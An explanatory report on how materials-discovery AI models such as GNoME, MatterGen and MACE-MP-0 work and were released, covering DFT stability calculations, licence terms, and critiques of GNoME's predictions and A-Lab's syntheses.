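# How Materials Discovery Models Are Released: GNoME, MatterGen, MACE-MP and Meta's Open Datasets

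## What materials models compute and which parts can be released

Materials discovery models are machine-learning systems that predict, propose or simulate arrangements of atoms in solids. Most deal with crystals, in which a small block of atoms, the unit cell, repeats in every direction. Chemists found most known crystals by experiment, often by trial and error, but there are far too many possible combinations of elements and arrangements to make and measure them all. A model can sort through hundreds of thousands of candidates before anyone tries to make one in a lab.

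Since 2023, several groups have introduced prominent models of this kind, with very different release terms. Google DeepMind published the crystals that its system GNoME predicted but did not release the trained model. Microsoft released all of MatterGen, which proposes new crystals. A group led from Cambridge released MACE-MP-0, which simulates the motion of atoms, under one of the most permissive software licences in use. Meta released its large datasets openly but attached conditions to the models it trained on them. Comparing these decisions requires some understanding of what the models compute and which parts a developer can release.

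### Density functional theory

Almost every number in the field derives from density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for calculating a structure's energy. Yang (2026), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation*, calls it the "main workhorse" of computational chemistry and materials science. In principle, the Schrödinger equation determines the energy of any arrangement of atoms, but nobody can solve it exactly for a real material because all the electrons repel each other and have to be described together. DFT replaces this joint description with the electron density, a single function that gives the average number of electrons around each point in space.

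The program starts from a rough estimate of the electron density. It calculates the energy levels that electrons would occupy in the field of that density and the atomic nuclei, builds a new density from those levels, and repeats until the density stops changing. The result is a total energy and a force on each atom. The program can then move the atoms along these forces, step by step, until they come to rest. This process is called relaxation.

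DFT uses an approximation, called the exchange-correlation functional, for the part of the electrons' interaction that has no known exact formula. The usual choice is PBE. A newer functional, SCAN, takes more computation but roughly halves the error in formation energies, according to *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The choice of functional can change whether a compound is predicted to be stable. In the paper's calculations, a nickel chloride with three chlorine atoms per nickel is stable under PBE but well short of stable under SCAN, and experiments have found only the chloride with two. A machine-learning model trained on PBE energies will reproduce PBE's errors.

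DFT is accurate enough to be useful, but so slow that it is worth replacing. Its computing time rises steeply with the number of atoms and the length of time simulated, which rules out exhaustive searches of large families of materials, as Metni, Ruple and colleagues point out in *Generative models for crystalline materials* (2025). The models in this report all either reduce the time spent on DFT or help researchers spend it on better candidates.

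### What "stable" means

A total energy means little by itself. What counts is the difference from some reference, and the usual reference is the pure elements. For barium titanate, BaTiO₃, the formation energy per atom is

E_f = [E(BaTiO₃) − E(Ba) − E(Ti) − 3E(O)] / 5

where each E on the right is a DFT energy and 5 is the number of atoms in the formula. The unit is the electronvolt per atom (eV/atom). For scale, the typical thermal energy of an atom at room temperature is about 0.025 eV. A negative value means that the compound has less energy than its separate elements, but that is a low bar: the compound must also compete with every other compound of the same elements. The convex hull, the set of lowest-energy compounds for given elements, settles that competition.

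Suppose elements A and B have only one known compound, AB, with a formation energy of −0.50 eV/atom. The pure elements sit at 0 by definition. On a graph of energy against the share of B atoms, A lies at share 0 and energy 0, and AB lies at share 0.5 and energy −0.50. The straight line between them is the hull on this side of the graph. A compound A₃B has a B share of one quarter, so it falls halfway along, where the line is at −0.25. This is the average energy the four atoms of A₃B would have if they instead formed one unit of AB and left two atoms as pure A, since (2 × −0.50 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.25 eV/atom.

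Now suppose a model proposes a crystal of A₃B and DFT gives it −0.30. This is 0.05 below the line, so no mixture of A and AB has a lower energy. The crystal is newly stable, and the hull now runs from A to A₃B and then to AB. Every other candidate is then compared with this lower hull. For example, the old hull was at −0.125 for the composition A₇B, so a crystal of A₇B at −0.13 would have counted as stable. The new hull is at −0.15 for that composition, which leaves the crystal 0.02 above it.

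If DFT instead gives the A₃B crystal −0.20 eV/atom, the crystal lies 0.05 eV/atom above the original hull and could lower its energy by that amount by breaking down into A and AB. It fails a strict test of stability but passes the 0.1 eV/atom cut-off that Microsoft's researchers chose for MatterGen. In this literature, "stable" can mean on the hull or within a stated distance of it.

The looser test can be justified because DFT has errors and many useful substances, such as diamond, sit above the hull. These metastable materials last because the path to the lower-energy state is blocked, at least on human timescales. The Materials Project's *Introduction*, the guide to a large public database of DFT results, describes a distance from the hull above 0.2 eV/atom as very large and notes that such a compound may be impossible to make. It adds that this limit varies considerably between chemistries.

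The harder problem is that a hull is only as reliable as the list of competing compounds used to build it. An and colleagues re-examined 894 materials that an earlier project had reported as stable. They set aside the rare-earth compounds, which DFT handles poorly, along with a few faulty or duplicate structures and 75 materials that the Materials Project already held, which left 603. When they recomputed the hulls with a fuller set of competing compounds, only 298 of the 603 were still stable. One that was no longer stable was VBr₅, a vanadium bromide that sits exactly on the hull if the comparison includes only the Materials Project's compounds. Two other vanadium bromides from the same batch of predictions lower the hull and leave VBr₅ 0.029 eV/atom above it. A count of "new stable materials" is therefore relative to a particular database on a particular date, and some materials in a large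 batch of discoveries can turn out to be unstable once the rest of the batch is added to the hull.

The calculation also leaves out temperature and pressure. The Materials Project's hulls hold at absolute zero and zero pressure, according to its *Phase Diagrams (PDs)* guide. The hull also doesn't show whether anyone has made a compound or whether it would be safe to handle.

### Three kinds of model

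Stability predictors estimate the energy of a candidate structure, which is then used to calculate its distance to the hull. Most are graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as a graph with atoms as nodes and links between neighbours. Information passes along the links for several rounds, so each atom's description comes to reflect its surroundings, and the model then computes an energy from these descriptions. The candidates come from other methods, such as swapping elements in known crystals or placing atoms at random. The predictor filters out the unpromising ones, DFT checks the rest, and the DFT results are added to the training set for the next round. This loop is called active learning. Its best-known product in materials science is GNoME's set of 2.2 million predicted structures, of which the developers count 380,000 as stable.

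Generative models propose new crystal structures, optionally with a requested property. The leading type, the diffusion model, learns from known crystals. Training gradually adds random noise to the atoms' positions and identities and to the shape of the unit cell, and the network learns to undo each step. To generate a crystal, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. Further training on labelled examples can steer the process toward a given stiffness or magnetic density, for example. MatterGen works this way. The proposed structures still need to be checked with DFT and against the hull, like any other candidates.

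An interatomic potential takes atoms and their positions and returns their energy and the forces on them. A simulation program uses the forces to calculate where each atom will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, then computes the forces at the new positions, and repeats this for perhaps a million steps. Many potentials compute only the energy and derive the forces from its slope, which prevents the simulated material from artificially gaining or losing energy. Some newer ones predict the forces directly, which is faster but doesn't guarantee this.

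Until recently, each potential covered one substance or a small family. A universal potential covers most of the elements without retraining. In *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) call MACE-MP-0 an excellent example of a universal potential, but they do not consider it a foundation model because it was trained for one task at one level of theory.

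An and colleagues used a MACE potential to test whether their 298 remaining candidates would be stable, first by calculating the crystals' natural vibrations and then by simulating each one at raised temperature for a nanosecond. DFT simulations of this kind usually cover only tens of picoseconds, roughly a hundredth of that time. Of the candidates, 166 passed both tests. The two tests disagreed on more than a third of the materials, so neither could have replaced the other. Even a nanosecond is too short to detect some changes in crystals, which can take microseconds or years.

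Potentials are weak at modeling rare events, long-range interactions and matter far from equilibrium, such as liquids and disordered solids, according to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (Van, Verma and colleagues, 2025). Most of the training examples are crystals at or near equilibrium, and potentials are most accurate for structures similar to these.

In practice, the three kinds of model are used in sequence. A generative model or a random search supplies structures, a potential relaxes them using little compute, a predictor (often the same potential) ranks them, and DFT provides the final check on the few that remain.

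### The Materials Project

All of these models need large numbers of DFT results to learn from, and the Materials Project was the main source for most of them. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory in California, founded the project in 2011. *Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API* (2024) reports that the project set out to compute the properties of all inorganic materials and give the results away, with an early emphasis on batteries. Its staff took crystal structures mostly from databases of experimental measurements, added hypothetical ones, and ran the same DFT procedure on each. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) lists 178,627 materials and more than 600,000 registered users.

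Horton and colleagues describe the Materials Project's role in machine learning as unforeseen at its launch. It came about partly because the project had kept the intermediate arrangements of atoms from each relaxation, with their energies and forces. These were the valuable part for anyone building a potential, because they provided many thousands of examples of atoms slightly out of place and the forces that push them back. The early universal potentials M3GNet and CHGNet were trained on this data, as was MACE-MP-0. Berkeley Lab announced in 2023 that GNoME had also been trained on the project's data and that Google DeepMind was adding its predicted stable crystals to the database. MatterGen used data from both the Materials Project and Alexandria, a larger collection of computed structures.

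Models trained on the same public databases share the same gaps. Metni and colleagues note that these databases over-represent the elements and structure types researchers have studied most, and that the effect on the models is hard to measure because there is no unbiased collection to compare with.

### The parts of a release

A materials model's developer can publish or withhold at least five things, each useful to outsiders in a different way, so "open" and "closed" are poor descriptions of such a model.

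| Part | What it contains | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | A fixed list of structures with computed energies | Search the list and try to make what is on it |
| Training data | Structures with DFT energies and often forces | Look up results directly, or train a new model |
| Code | The programs that define and train the model | Study the method, and rebuild the model given data and computing power |
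| Weights | The trained numbers that make the model usable | Run the model at once on any structure, in private |
| Fine-tuning code | Programs that adjust existing weights with a small new dataset | Adapt the model to a property or class of materials its developer did not cover |

With a model's weights, a user can explore materials the developer never considered, and the developer will not know. Code without the weights describes a model that someone must still train, and a list of predictions covers only the materials its developer included. Nobody can recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them. A developer who wants to keep some control can run the model on its own servers and return only the answers, or use gated access, which requires users to identify themselves and accept terms before they download the weights.

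The usefulness of each part also depends on which others are released. Someone who has the data and the code but not the weights can train the model themselves, but they must pay for computing time and some expert labour, and the cost may be large or quite modest depending on the model. Fine-tuning code is of little use without weights to tune.

Different parts of one system often carry different licences. MatterTune, a software package that fine-tunes other groups' models, is under the MIT licence. According to its *License Information*, the models it can load come under MIT, Apache 2.0, BSD (much like MIT), a non-commercial Creative Commons licence or a research licence from Meta, so users have to check the licence of the model they pick.

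The licences that recur in this report work as follows:

- The MIT licence allows any use, including sale, provided the copyright notice stays with the copies.
- Apache 2.0 allows the same and adds an express grant of patent rights and a duty to mark changed files.
- CC BY, a Creative Commons licence common for data, allows any use with credit to the source.
- CC BY-NC allows the same except for commercial purposes.
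- Academic-only licences admit researchers at universities and similar bodies and exclude companies, or require them to negotiate separately.
- Licences with an acceptable use policy grant broad rights but list forbidden uses, which may include weapons or military work.

Only the last kind addresses misuse. CC BY-NC would stop a battery company from using the work commercially, but not a hobbyist who intends harm and has no plan to make money.

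A licence sets legal terms, which a technical barrier may or may not enforce. The Materials Project, for example, allows commercial use of its own data with credit, but offers the GNoME entries under CC BY-NC. Users of its website or standard software must accept those terms before they can see the entries. According to the project's *Access-controlled Data* guide, anyone who downloads directly from the underlying storage bypasses this check. The project considers this acceptable but holds users responsible for following the terms.

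### The synthesis gap and marginal risk

When developers discuss what a release might lead to, they bring up the synthesis gap, which is the work between predicting a structure and making the substance in a laboratory. A structure file gives the positions of the atoms but not a way to make the material. A chemist has to find starting materials, a sequence of reactions, and temperatures and times at which the wanted crystal forms before competing ones, and then separate it from any by-products. *Beyond Structure* (Lambard, 2026) lists these obstacles along with cost, scale-up and starting materials that are toxic, explosive or legally restricted. Horton and colleagues, who run the database used for many hull calculations, likewise treat distance from the hull as approximate guidance that does not establish that anyone can make a compound.

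Estimates of the gap depend on what is counted. Lambard reports that laboratories have made fewer than 2% of more than 50,000 low-energy compounds from large computational surveys, but this figure overstates the difficulty because nobody has tried to make most of them. In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) scored unmade structures from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria for how likely a laboratory was to succeed. They attempted 16 of the promising ones and made 7 in three days of experiments, a far higher rate but for a hand-picked group. An and colleagues also selected a small group from their original 894. A final check with SCAN cut the 166 remaining candidates to 109, and they recommended 25 of those as the best targets for synthesis.

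The other idea, marginal risk, comes from the wider debate over open AI models and means the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Estimating it requires choosing a specific harmful task, then asking how far a person could get using textbooks, public databases, ordinary DFT programs and existing models, and how much further the new release would take them. A model that covers a dangerous subject can therefore pose little marginal risk if the dangerous knowledge is already public. The baseline also changes over time, so the same weights might add a good deal in the year the first group publishes such a model, but almost nothing once five comparable models are available to download.

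## GNoME: predictions published, trained weights withheld

GNoME, short for Graph Networks for Materials Exploration, is a set of stability predictors that Google DeepMind built to search for new inorganic crystals. On 29 November 2023 the company announced 2.2 million predicted structures and began publishing the most stable of them, together with code that defines its models. It did not publish the trained weights, so outsiders could not run their own searches with the trained models, and most of what they have since learned about GNoME comes from examining the published structures.

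### How the search worked

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe six rounds of active learning, in which the team proposed candidates, filtered them, checked them with DFT and retrained the networks. The team trained the first networks on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project as it stood in 2018. They derived new candidates from materials in 2021 copies of the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database, a similar collection.

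The main source of candidates was substitution, in which a program replaces one element in a known crystal with another. Chemists had earlier used known compounds to estimate how readily each element replaces another. Those estimates keep a search close to familiar chemistry because rare elements have few recorded swaps. The GNoME team changed the formula so that it no longer penalized swaps involving rare elements.

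They also allowed partial swaps. In a crystal of the form A₂B₂O₆, one metal fills all the B positions, and replacing every B atom only gives another crystal of the same form. Replacing half of them can give a double perovskite, A₂BB′O₆, in which two metals occupy separate positions. The program used the crystal's symmetry to select which atoms to replace, which kept the number of combinations manageable. Full and partial swaps together produced more than a billion candidates. Of the final 381,000 stable structures, 232,477 came from a partial swap.

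Substituted atoms start in the positions of the atoms they replace, so the bond lengths are slightly wrong. The filter therefore tried each candidate at 20 volumes, from 80% to 120% of the starting volume, and kept the lowest predicted energy. Ten separately trained networks made each prediction, and the team took the median and used the spread between networks as a measure of uncertainty. Among candidates within 0.05 eV/atom of the hull, only the one with the lowest predicted energy for each composition went on to DFT.

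Another route started from a chemical formula alone. Chemists usually screen formulas by checking that the ions' charges balance, but a strict check would rule out real compounds such as the lithium silicide Li₁₅Si₄, so the team loosened it. A network then estimated the energy from the proportions of the elements. If a formula looked promising, a program generated 100 arrangements of its atoms, more or less at random, and relaxed each one with DFT. Many relaxations failed, and the team could not work out why nearly all of them failed for certain formulas.

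The DFT calculations used the PBE functional and mostly the Materials Project's settings, so that old and new energies were comparable. The newly found stable crystals became parents for the next round. The hit rate in the table is the share of DFT-tested candidates that were stable when compared with the Materials Project.

| Measure | At the start | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, candidates with a structure | under 6% | over 80% |
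| Hit rate, candidates from a formula alone | under 3% | 33% |
| Average error in predicted energy | 0.021 eV/atom | 0.011 eV/atom |

Merchant and colleagues put the hit rate of earlier work at 1% for candidates based on a formula alone. They also found that their models' error fell as a power law as the training data grew. They could make more data by running more DFT calculations, whereas developers of language models depend on text that people have already written.

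### What the search found

The search produced 2.2 million structures that lie below the earlier convex hull. When the team rebuilt the hull with all the new structures included, 381,000 of them were on it. Other GNoME structures had displaced the rest, roughly five in six. Adding the known crystals that were still stable brought the total to 421,000. GNoME's structures also displaced at least 5,000 materials previously considered stable, and Merchant and colleagues accept that later discoveries could do the same to theirs. For comparison, the number of stable crystals found by everyone else grew from 35,000 to 48,000 between 2021 and 2023.

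The team recalculated some of these results with r²SCAN, a revised version of the SCAN functional, to check that they did not depend too heavily on PBE. With r²SCAN, 84% of the compounds with two or three elements remained stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element compounds they tested.

Evidence from laboratories is thinner than the publicity suggested. In January 2023 the team searched the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of experimentally determined crystals, and found 736 structures that matched GNoME's. In the company's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) wrote that outside laboratories had made these 736 "new structures" in concurrent work. According to the methods section of the Nature paper, however, only 184 of the 736 were new discoveries since the project began. The other 552 show that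 the method can arrive at real crystals, but they were not predictions that chemists later confirmed. The matching was strict, so 184 is probably an undercount. It is also about 0.05% of GNoME's list, and since nobody had set out to make the rest, this share can't be used to estimate how many could be made.

The search also led to a universal potential, which may be more useful than the list. The team trained it on the intermediate steps of GNoME's relaxations, which amounted to hundreds of millions of DFT calculations. Although its training data included no simulations of atoms in motion, it could simulate melted structures and crystals with missing atoms. In one test, it simulated 623 compositions absent from its training data at 1,000 K to predict which conduct ions well enough for possible use in batteries. On one test material, it also outperformed a specialised potential trained on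 hundreds of DFT snapshots of that material. *Scaling up materials discovery via deep learning* (Aykol, 2024), a set of slides by one of GNoME's developers, presents GNoME as a "foundation model" that works for the entire periodic table.

### What Google DeepMind released

The Nature paper's data statement lists the stable structures, the recomputed energies of older materials and the r²SCAN results for release, but does not mention trained models. The files are in Google DeepMind's public repository, *Materials Discovery* (2023), which contained the following in June 2025.

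| Part | What is available | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Structures and DFT energies on the final hull, and since August 2024 everything within 0.001 eV/atom of it: more than 520,000 materials | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Training data | The same final structures and energies, without the intermediate steps and forces | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Code | Definitions of both kinds of network, basic settings for the potential, and notebooks for exploring the data | Apache 2.0 |
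| Weights | None, for either the stability predictors or the potential | |
| Fine-tuning code | None | |

The August 2024 expansion helps with the problem of shifting hulls by including crystals slightly above the hull. An energy difference of 0.001 eV/atom is well within DFT's margin of error, so a chemist studying one family of compounds wants to see these crystals as well as those on the hull. Most of the 2.2 million structures remain unpublished.

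The repository also lists planned additions: reference structures and search paths, notebooks and settings for training the models, and further properties such as electronic band structure. The list has never included trained weights. As of June 2025, a year and a half after the launch, Google DeepMind had not marked any of the items as complete.

An outsider with these files can search half a million candidates for a battery material, or train a stability predictor on the published energies. Rebuilding the potential is much harder because its training requires the intermediate steps of the DFT calculations, which are missing from the files. Anyone who wants those steps has to rerun the calculations or use a smaller public dataset. The training itself was modest by the standards of large AI models, since the team used four of Google's TPU v3 chips for a network of 16 million parameters.

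### GNoME's records in the Materials Project

Many chemists will see GNoME's predictions only in the Materials Project, without ever opening the repository. Berkeley Lab announced that the database would receive nearly 400,000 compounds, and called the donation the largest addition of structure and stability data any group had made to it. The staff added the compounds slowly because they first recalculated each material's energies.

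The release of 18 December 2024 contained the first 15,000 of about 120,000 recalculated materials. In the materials science forum thread *DeepMind GNoME project*, staff explained that every GNoME record carries the licence tag "BY-NC", while the database's own records carry "BY-C". The database leaves GNoME materials out of the data it sends to users registered as commercial. The count later reached 45,608. In another thread, *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, staff wrote that they planned to release about 119,000 materials found stable under r²SCAN and hoped to add the rest of the 381,000 eventually. They were holding back the next 73,000 for a while to make sure the servers could handle them.

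The tag makes the non-commercial condition easy to notice but does little to restrict access to the list. The whole list has been free to download from Google DeepMind since 2023, and at least one volunteer project, *optimade-gnome*, has hosted part of it on its own server with a warning to check the licence.

### Possible reasons for withholding the weights

Google DeepMind did not explain in the paper, the announcement or the repository why it withheld the weights. The decision is a little odd, because Merchant and colleagues end their paper by looking forward to "pretrained, general-purpose GNoME models" as tools for a wide range of applications. Commercial interest, practical difficulty and concern about misuse could each explain it.

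The licences are some evidence of a commercial motive. A company that reserves commercial use of its data evidently thinks the data might be valuable, and the weights condense far more data than the published list contains. Firms would also pay for the battery conductors and layered electronic materials that the announcement highlights. But the code is under Apache 2.0, so competitors may build on it freely. That would make sense if the team considered the calculations valuable and the network design ordinary. However, non-commercial licences are also common in academic work where nobody has a product in mind.

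Practical difficulty explains part of the pattern. The repository is labelled a research project with bugs and "sharp edges", and the unticked list suggests that its developers moved on to other things. Preparing an internal system for outside users takes time, and the filter needed ten networks and machinery for handling billions of structures. Effort alone is a weak explanation for leaving out the potential's weights, because they would fit in a file of about 65 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and the code that defines the network is already public.

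The paper's main text does not discuss misuse. The repository's disclaimer restricts the data to "theoretical modeling only", advises caution and rules out medical and clinical use, but it doesn't mention weapons, explosives or toxic substances. Nothing suggests that Google DeepMind withheld the weights to prevent misuse, though withholding them while publishing a fixed list of predictions would be a coherent precaution. Any protective effect was temporary, because other groups soon released open potentials such as MACE-MP-0.

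Any or all of the three explanations could be true. Citing GNoME as a precedent for withholding a materials model on safety grounds would be a mistake.

### Novelty, disorder and radioactive elements

Publishing the list allowed chemists to check it. Cheetham and Seshadri, experimentalists with decades of experience making new compounds, did so in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024). They read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries then in the Materials Project's GNoME collection, picked ten more at random from the 384,870 in the repository, and compiled symmetry statistics for the full set. They proposed that an important prediction should be credible, novel and useful, and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were all three.

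Their most serious objection is that GNoME's calculations cannot represent disorder. When two elements are chemically alike, their atoms usually mix at random over the same positions in a crystal, but every position in a DFT cell must hold a definite element. One entry, TbSmSeO₂, puts terbium and samarium on separate positions, although the two ions have the same charge and their radii differ by only about 4%. In a real sample they would almost certainly mix, forming a variant of La₂SeO₂, a structure chemists have known since 1960.

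A rough calculation shows why. If two kinds of ion fill a set of positions at random in equal numbers, the disorder lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 1,000 °C, kT is 0.110 eV, which gives 0.076 eV per position. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ are such ions, so the gain is

2 × 0.076 / 5 ≈ 0.03 eV/atom

The ordered crystal is more stable only if its energy is lower than the mixed one's by more than the entropy term, which is unlikely when the two ions are so similar. DFT at absolute zero omits this term, so it can place the ordered crystal on the hull by a margin of a few thousandths of an electronvolt. That prediction may be correct at absolute zero, but crystals are made at higher temperatures, where the entropy term matters.

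The same problem appears across the whole list. Putting similar atoms on separate positions lowers a crystal's symmetry, and Cheetham and Seshadri found that GNoME's crystals are far less symmetric than real ones. The four most common symmetry types in the list all lack a centre of symmetry, and together make up about a third of the entries. Among the 24 most common types in the ICSD, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of structures. Partial substitution probably explains much of this difference, since it splits one element's positions between two elements and contributed to about 60% of the stable structures.

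For each of the ten random entries, they found a known crystal with essentially the same structure, though only one had the same symmetry. For example, a compound of hafnium, iridium, nitrogen, niobium and zirconium matches a known zirconium iridium nitride once one allows for the near-identical chemistry of hafnium and zirconium. Ten is a small sample, but finding a match for every entry is unlikely to be chance. The result also seems hard to reconcile with the 45,500 new structure types that Merchant and colleagues counted. Differing definitions may explain part of the gap, since software can count each ordered version of a disordered crystal as a separate type.

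Other entries are impractical because they contain radioactive elements. The list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, which exist only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium contains less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up about 11% of the list, and a one-line filter would have removed them. Some other entries break the usual valence rules, such as a fluoride with 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms.

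Cheetham and Seshadri also thought the word "material" should be reserved for compounds with some demonstrated use, and by that standard GNoME had found none. But they welcomed a longer list of known compounds, because they thought most breakthroughs come from exploring compounds that chemists already know about. They judged the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound, and they expected the list to include some striking compounds, although they had not yet seen one.

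In 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* (2024), Google DeepMind replied that it stood by all the claims in the paper. It pointed out that outside scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials, and that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. That is a fair answer to the complaint about familiar structures, but it does not address disorder, which would make the crystal produced in the lab different from the predicted one. Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, told 404 Media that many of the predictions were "clearly nonsensical".

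The two sides were partly discussing different things. Merchant and colleagues claimed stability in a defined calculation, and the criticism doesn't overturn their count on those terms. But they also described the result as an order-of-magnitude expansion in "stable materials known to humanity", which readers may take to mean substances that someone could make and use. The critics have the better case on that point. The energies can still be useful. Aykol cites a group of chemists who used GNoME's predicted stabilities to guide experiments and made new four-element chlorides.

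### A-Lab and the move into laboratories

On the day of the GNoME announcement, Nature also published a paper on A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley Lab. The work was less closely connected to GNoME than it appeared. A-Lab's targets came from the Materials Project, and GNoME's data served as a further check on their stability. Cubuk and Merchant were among the paper's many co-authors, but Google DeepMind did not run the experiments. GNoME's critics soon turned their attention to the paper because it seemed to supply the experimental proof that GNoME's list of predicted materials lacked.

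A-Lab's software proposes a recipe based on published ones. Robots mix and heat the powders, then measure how the product scatters X-rays, which gives a pattern of peaks that depends on the crystal structure. An algorithm uses the pattern to identify what is in the sample and changes the recipe if less than half of the sample is the target compound. The team reported that A-Lab made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted over 17 days, and then two more with human help.

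Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. They found problems, often more than one, with 35 of the 36 that A-Lab had classed as full successes. In 24 cases there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known. In 18 the calculated pattern fitted the measured one too poorly to support any conclusion. In 8 the A-Lab team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted, and 3 compounds were already in the ICSD.

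Their analysis of Mg₃NiO₄ gives a good idea of the reasoning. The Materials Project predicts a crystal in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, and such a crystal would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21°. A-Lab's sample has no such peak. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are also known to mix in any proportion, and the edge of the repeating cube shrinks evenly from 4.214 Å in the pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 Å in the pure nickel oxide. A mixture with three parts magnesium to one part nickel should therefore have an edge of

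0.75 × 4.214 + 0.25 × 4.172 ≈ 4.203 Å

which is the value A-Lab reported. The robots had made an ordinary mixed oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were relatives of Naples yellow, a lead antimony pigment that Leeman and colleagues trace back to ancient Egypt.

The critics had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they did not present their own fits as final. Gerbrand Ceder, who led A-Lab, had responded to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he posted additional data in support of the syntheses and conceded that a person could analyse the samples better, but argued that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told the magazine that the approach deserved high-level publication, but that a knowledgeable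 human was still needed to decide what the robots had made.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) issued the formal correction in *Author Correction*, explaining that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also removed "novel materials" from the paper's title, which is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The team re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand, and reviewers checked the work. The team upheld the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes, found the other four inconclusive, and dropped one further compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake. Their defence of most of the syntheses contradicts Leeman and colleagues less than it appears to if a disordered crystal of the right composition counts as a success.

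The part of the result that holds up is still an achievement. In under three weeks, a machine chose recipes for dozens of inorganic powders and in most cases produced roughly the intended material. But this does not support the idea that GNoME's list is full of new substances ready for a robot to make.

Cubuk, who worked on GNoME, left Google DeepMind in 2025 and founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT. According to Latitude Media, the company raised a $300 million seed round led by the investor Andreessen Horowitz, and it combines AI for materials, physics and chemistry with physical experiments. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for its own automated materials laboratory in the UK. By then, investors considered this kind of expertise very valuable. That makes a commercial motive for withholding GNoME's weights easier to believe, but it is weak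 evidence of Google DeepMind's reasons two years earlier.

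## MatterGen: a generative model released in full

Microsoft Research's AI for Science team developed MatterGen, a diffusion model that proposes new inorganic crystals. *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) first described the model in December 2023, within weeks of the GNoME announcement. Microsoft released almost all of it on 16 January 2025, the day the final paper appeared in Nature. Anyone can download the weights, the training data, and the code for training and fine-tuning without filling in a form or accepting terms beyond the licence.

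### How MatterGen generates a crystal

In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used separate kinds of noise for the elements, the atomic positions and the unit cell.

Elements are categories, so noise can't change them gradually. Instead, during training, MatterGen blanks them out at random, a few more at each step, until none are left. Atom positions are fractions of the cell's edge lengths, and because the cell repeats, an atom that leaves through one face re-enters through the opposite one. With enough noise, an atom could be anywhere in the cell. The same fractional shift covers a greater distance in a larger cell, so the team divided the position noise by the cube root of the number of atoms, which halves it for a cell of eight atoms compared with a cell of one. As noise is added, the cell drifts toward a cube with the average density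 of the training data.

Generation reverses this process in 1,000 steps. The program starts with a random cell and blank atoms in random positions. At each step, a graph neural network takes in the whole noisy crystal and estimates how to correct the cell, elements and positions together. MatterGen can therefore keep adjusting the cell as it refines the atoms. An earlier model, CDVAE, predicted the cell first and never revised it, so any error in the cell remained in the finished crystal.

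The network has 46.8 million parameters. Its training set contains 607,683 structures from the Materials Project and Alexandria, each with at most 20 atoms in the cell and an energy within 0.1 eV/atom of the hull. The team trained it for 1.74 million steps, with 512 structures per step, on eight Nvidia A100 chips. The model card that accompanies the weights, Microsoft Research's *MatterGen*, gives a time of about six minutes for one pass through the data. The whole run therefore took roughly

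1,740,000 × 512 / 607,683 ≈ 1,470 passes ≈ 147 hours

or about six days, which many university groups could afford to repeat.

### Steering it toward a property

To generate structures with a chosen property, the team added small modules that feed the requested value into each layer of the base model, then fine-tuned it on labelled structures. The modules have no effect at first, so fine-tuning starts from the base model's behaviour and then adjusts both the original weights and those in the modules. This fine-tuning works with fairly little data. The team had about 605,000 labelled structures for magnetic density, but only 42,000 for band gap (which determines whether a material conducts electricity) and 5,000 for bulk modulus (resistance to being compressed).

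During generation, the network calculates each correction twice, once with the requested value and once without it. The program then exaggerates the difference:

guided correction = γ × (with the request) + (1 − γ) × (without it)

The team set γ to 2. If the network would move an atom by 0.03 with the request and by 0.01 without it, the program moves it by 2 × 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.05. A higher γ brings the crystals closer to the target but makes them less varied and less realistic. Each new combination of properties needs its own fine-tuned model.

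### Results in calculation

The main measure of success is the share of generated structures that are stable, unique and new. Stable means no more than 0.1 eV/atom above the hull, unique means unlike the others in the batch, and new means absent from a reference collection of about 968,000 structures. In a test of 1,024 structures, 38.57% met all three conditions. The stability cut-off is loose: about 75% of the structures met it, but only 3% were on or below the hull. If stable structures must be on or below the hull, the share meeting all three conditions falls to 1.7%.

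Zeni and colleagues say that MatterGen's structures are more than twice as likely to be stable and new as those of earlier models, but the earlier models had much less training data. The repository's guide, *MatterGen*, gives results for MatterGen and a competing model, DiffCSP, with both the smaller and larger amounts of training data.

| Share stable, unique and new | About 45,000 training structures | About 600,000 training structures |
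|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 22.27% | 38.57% |
| DiffCSP | 12.71% | 33.27% |

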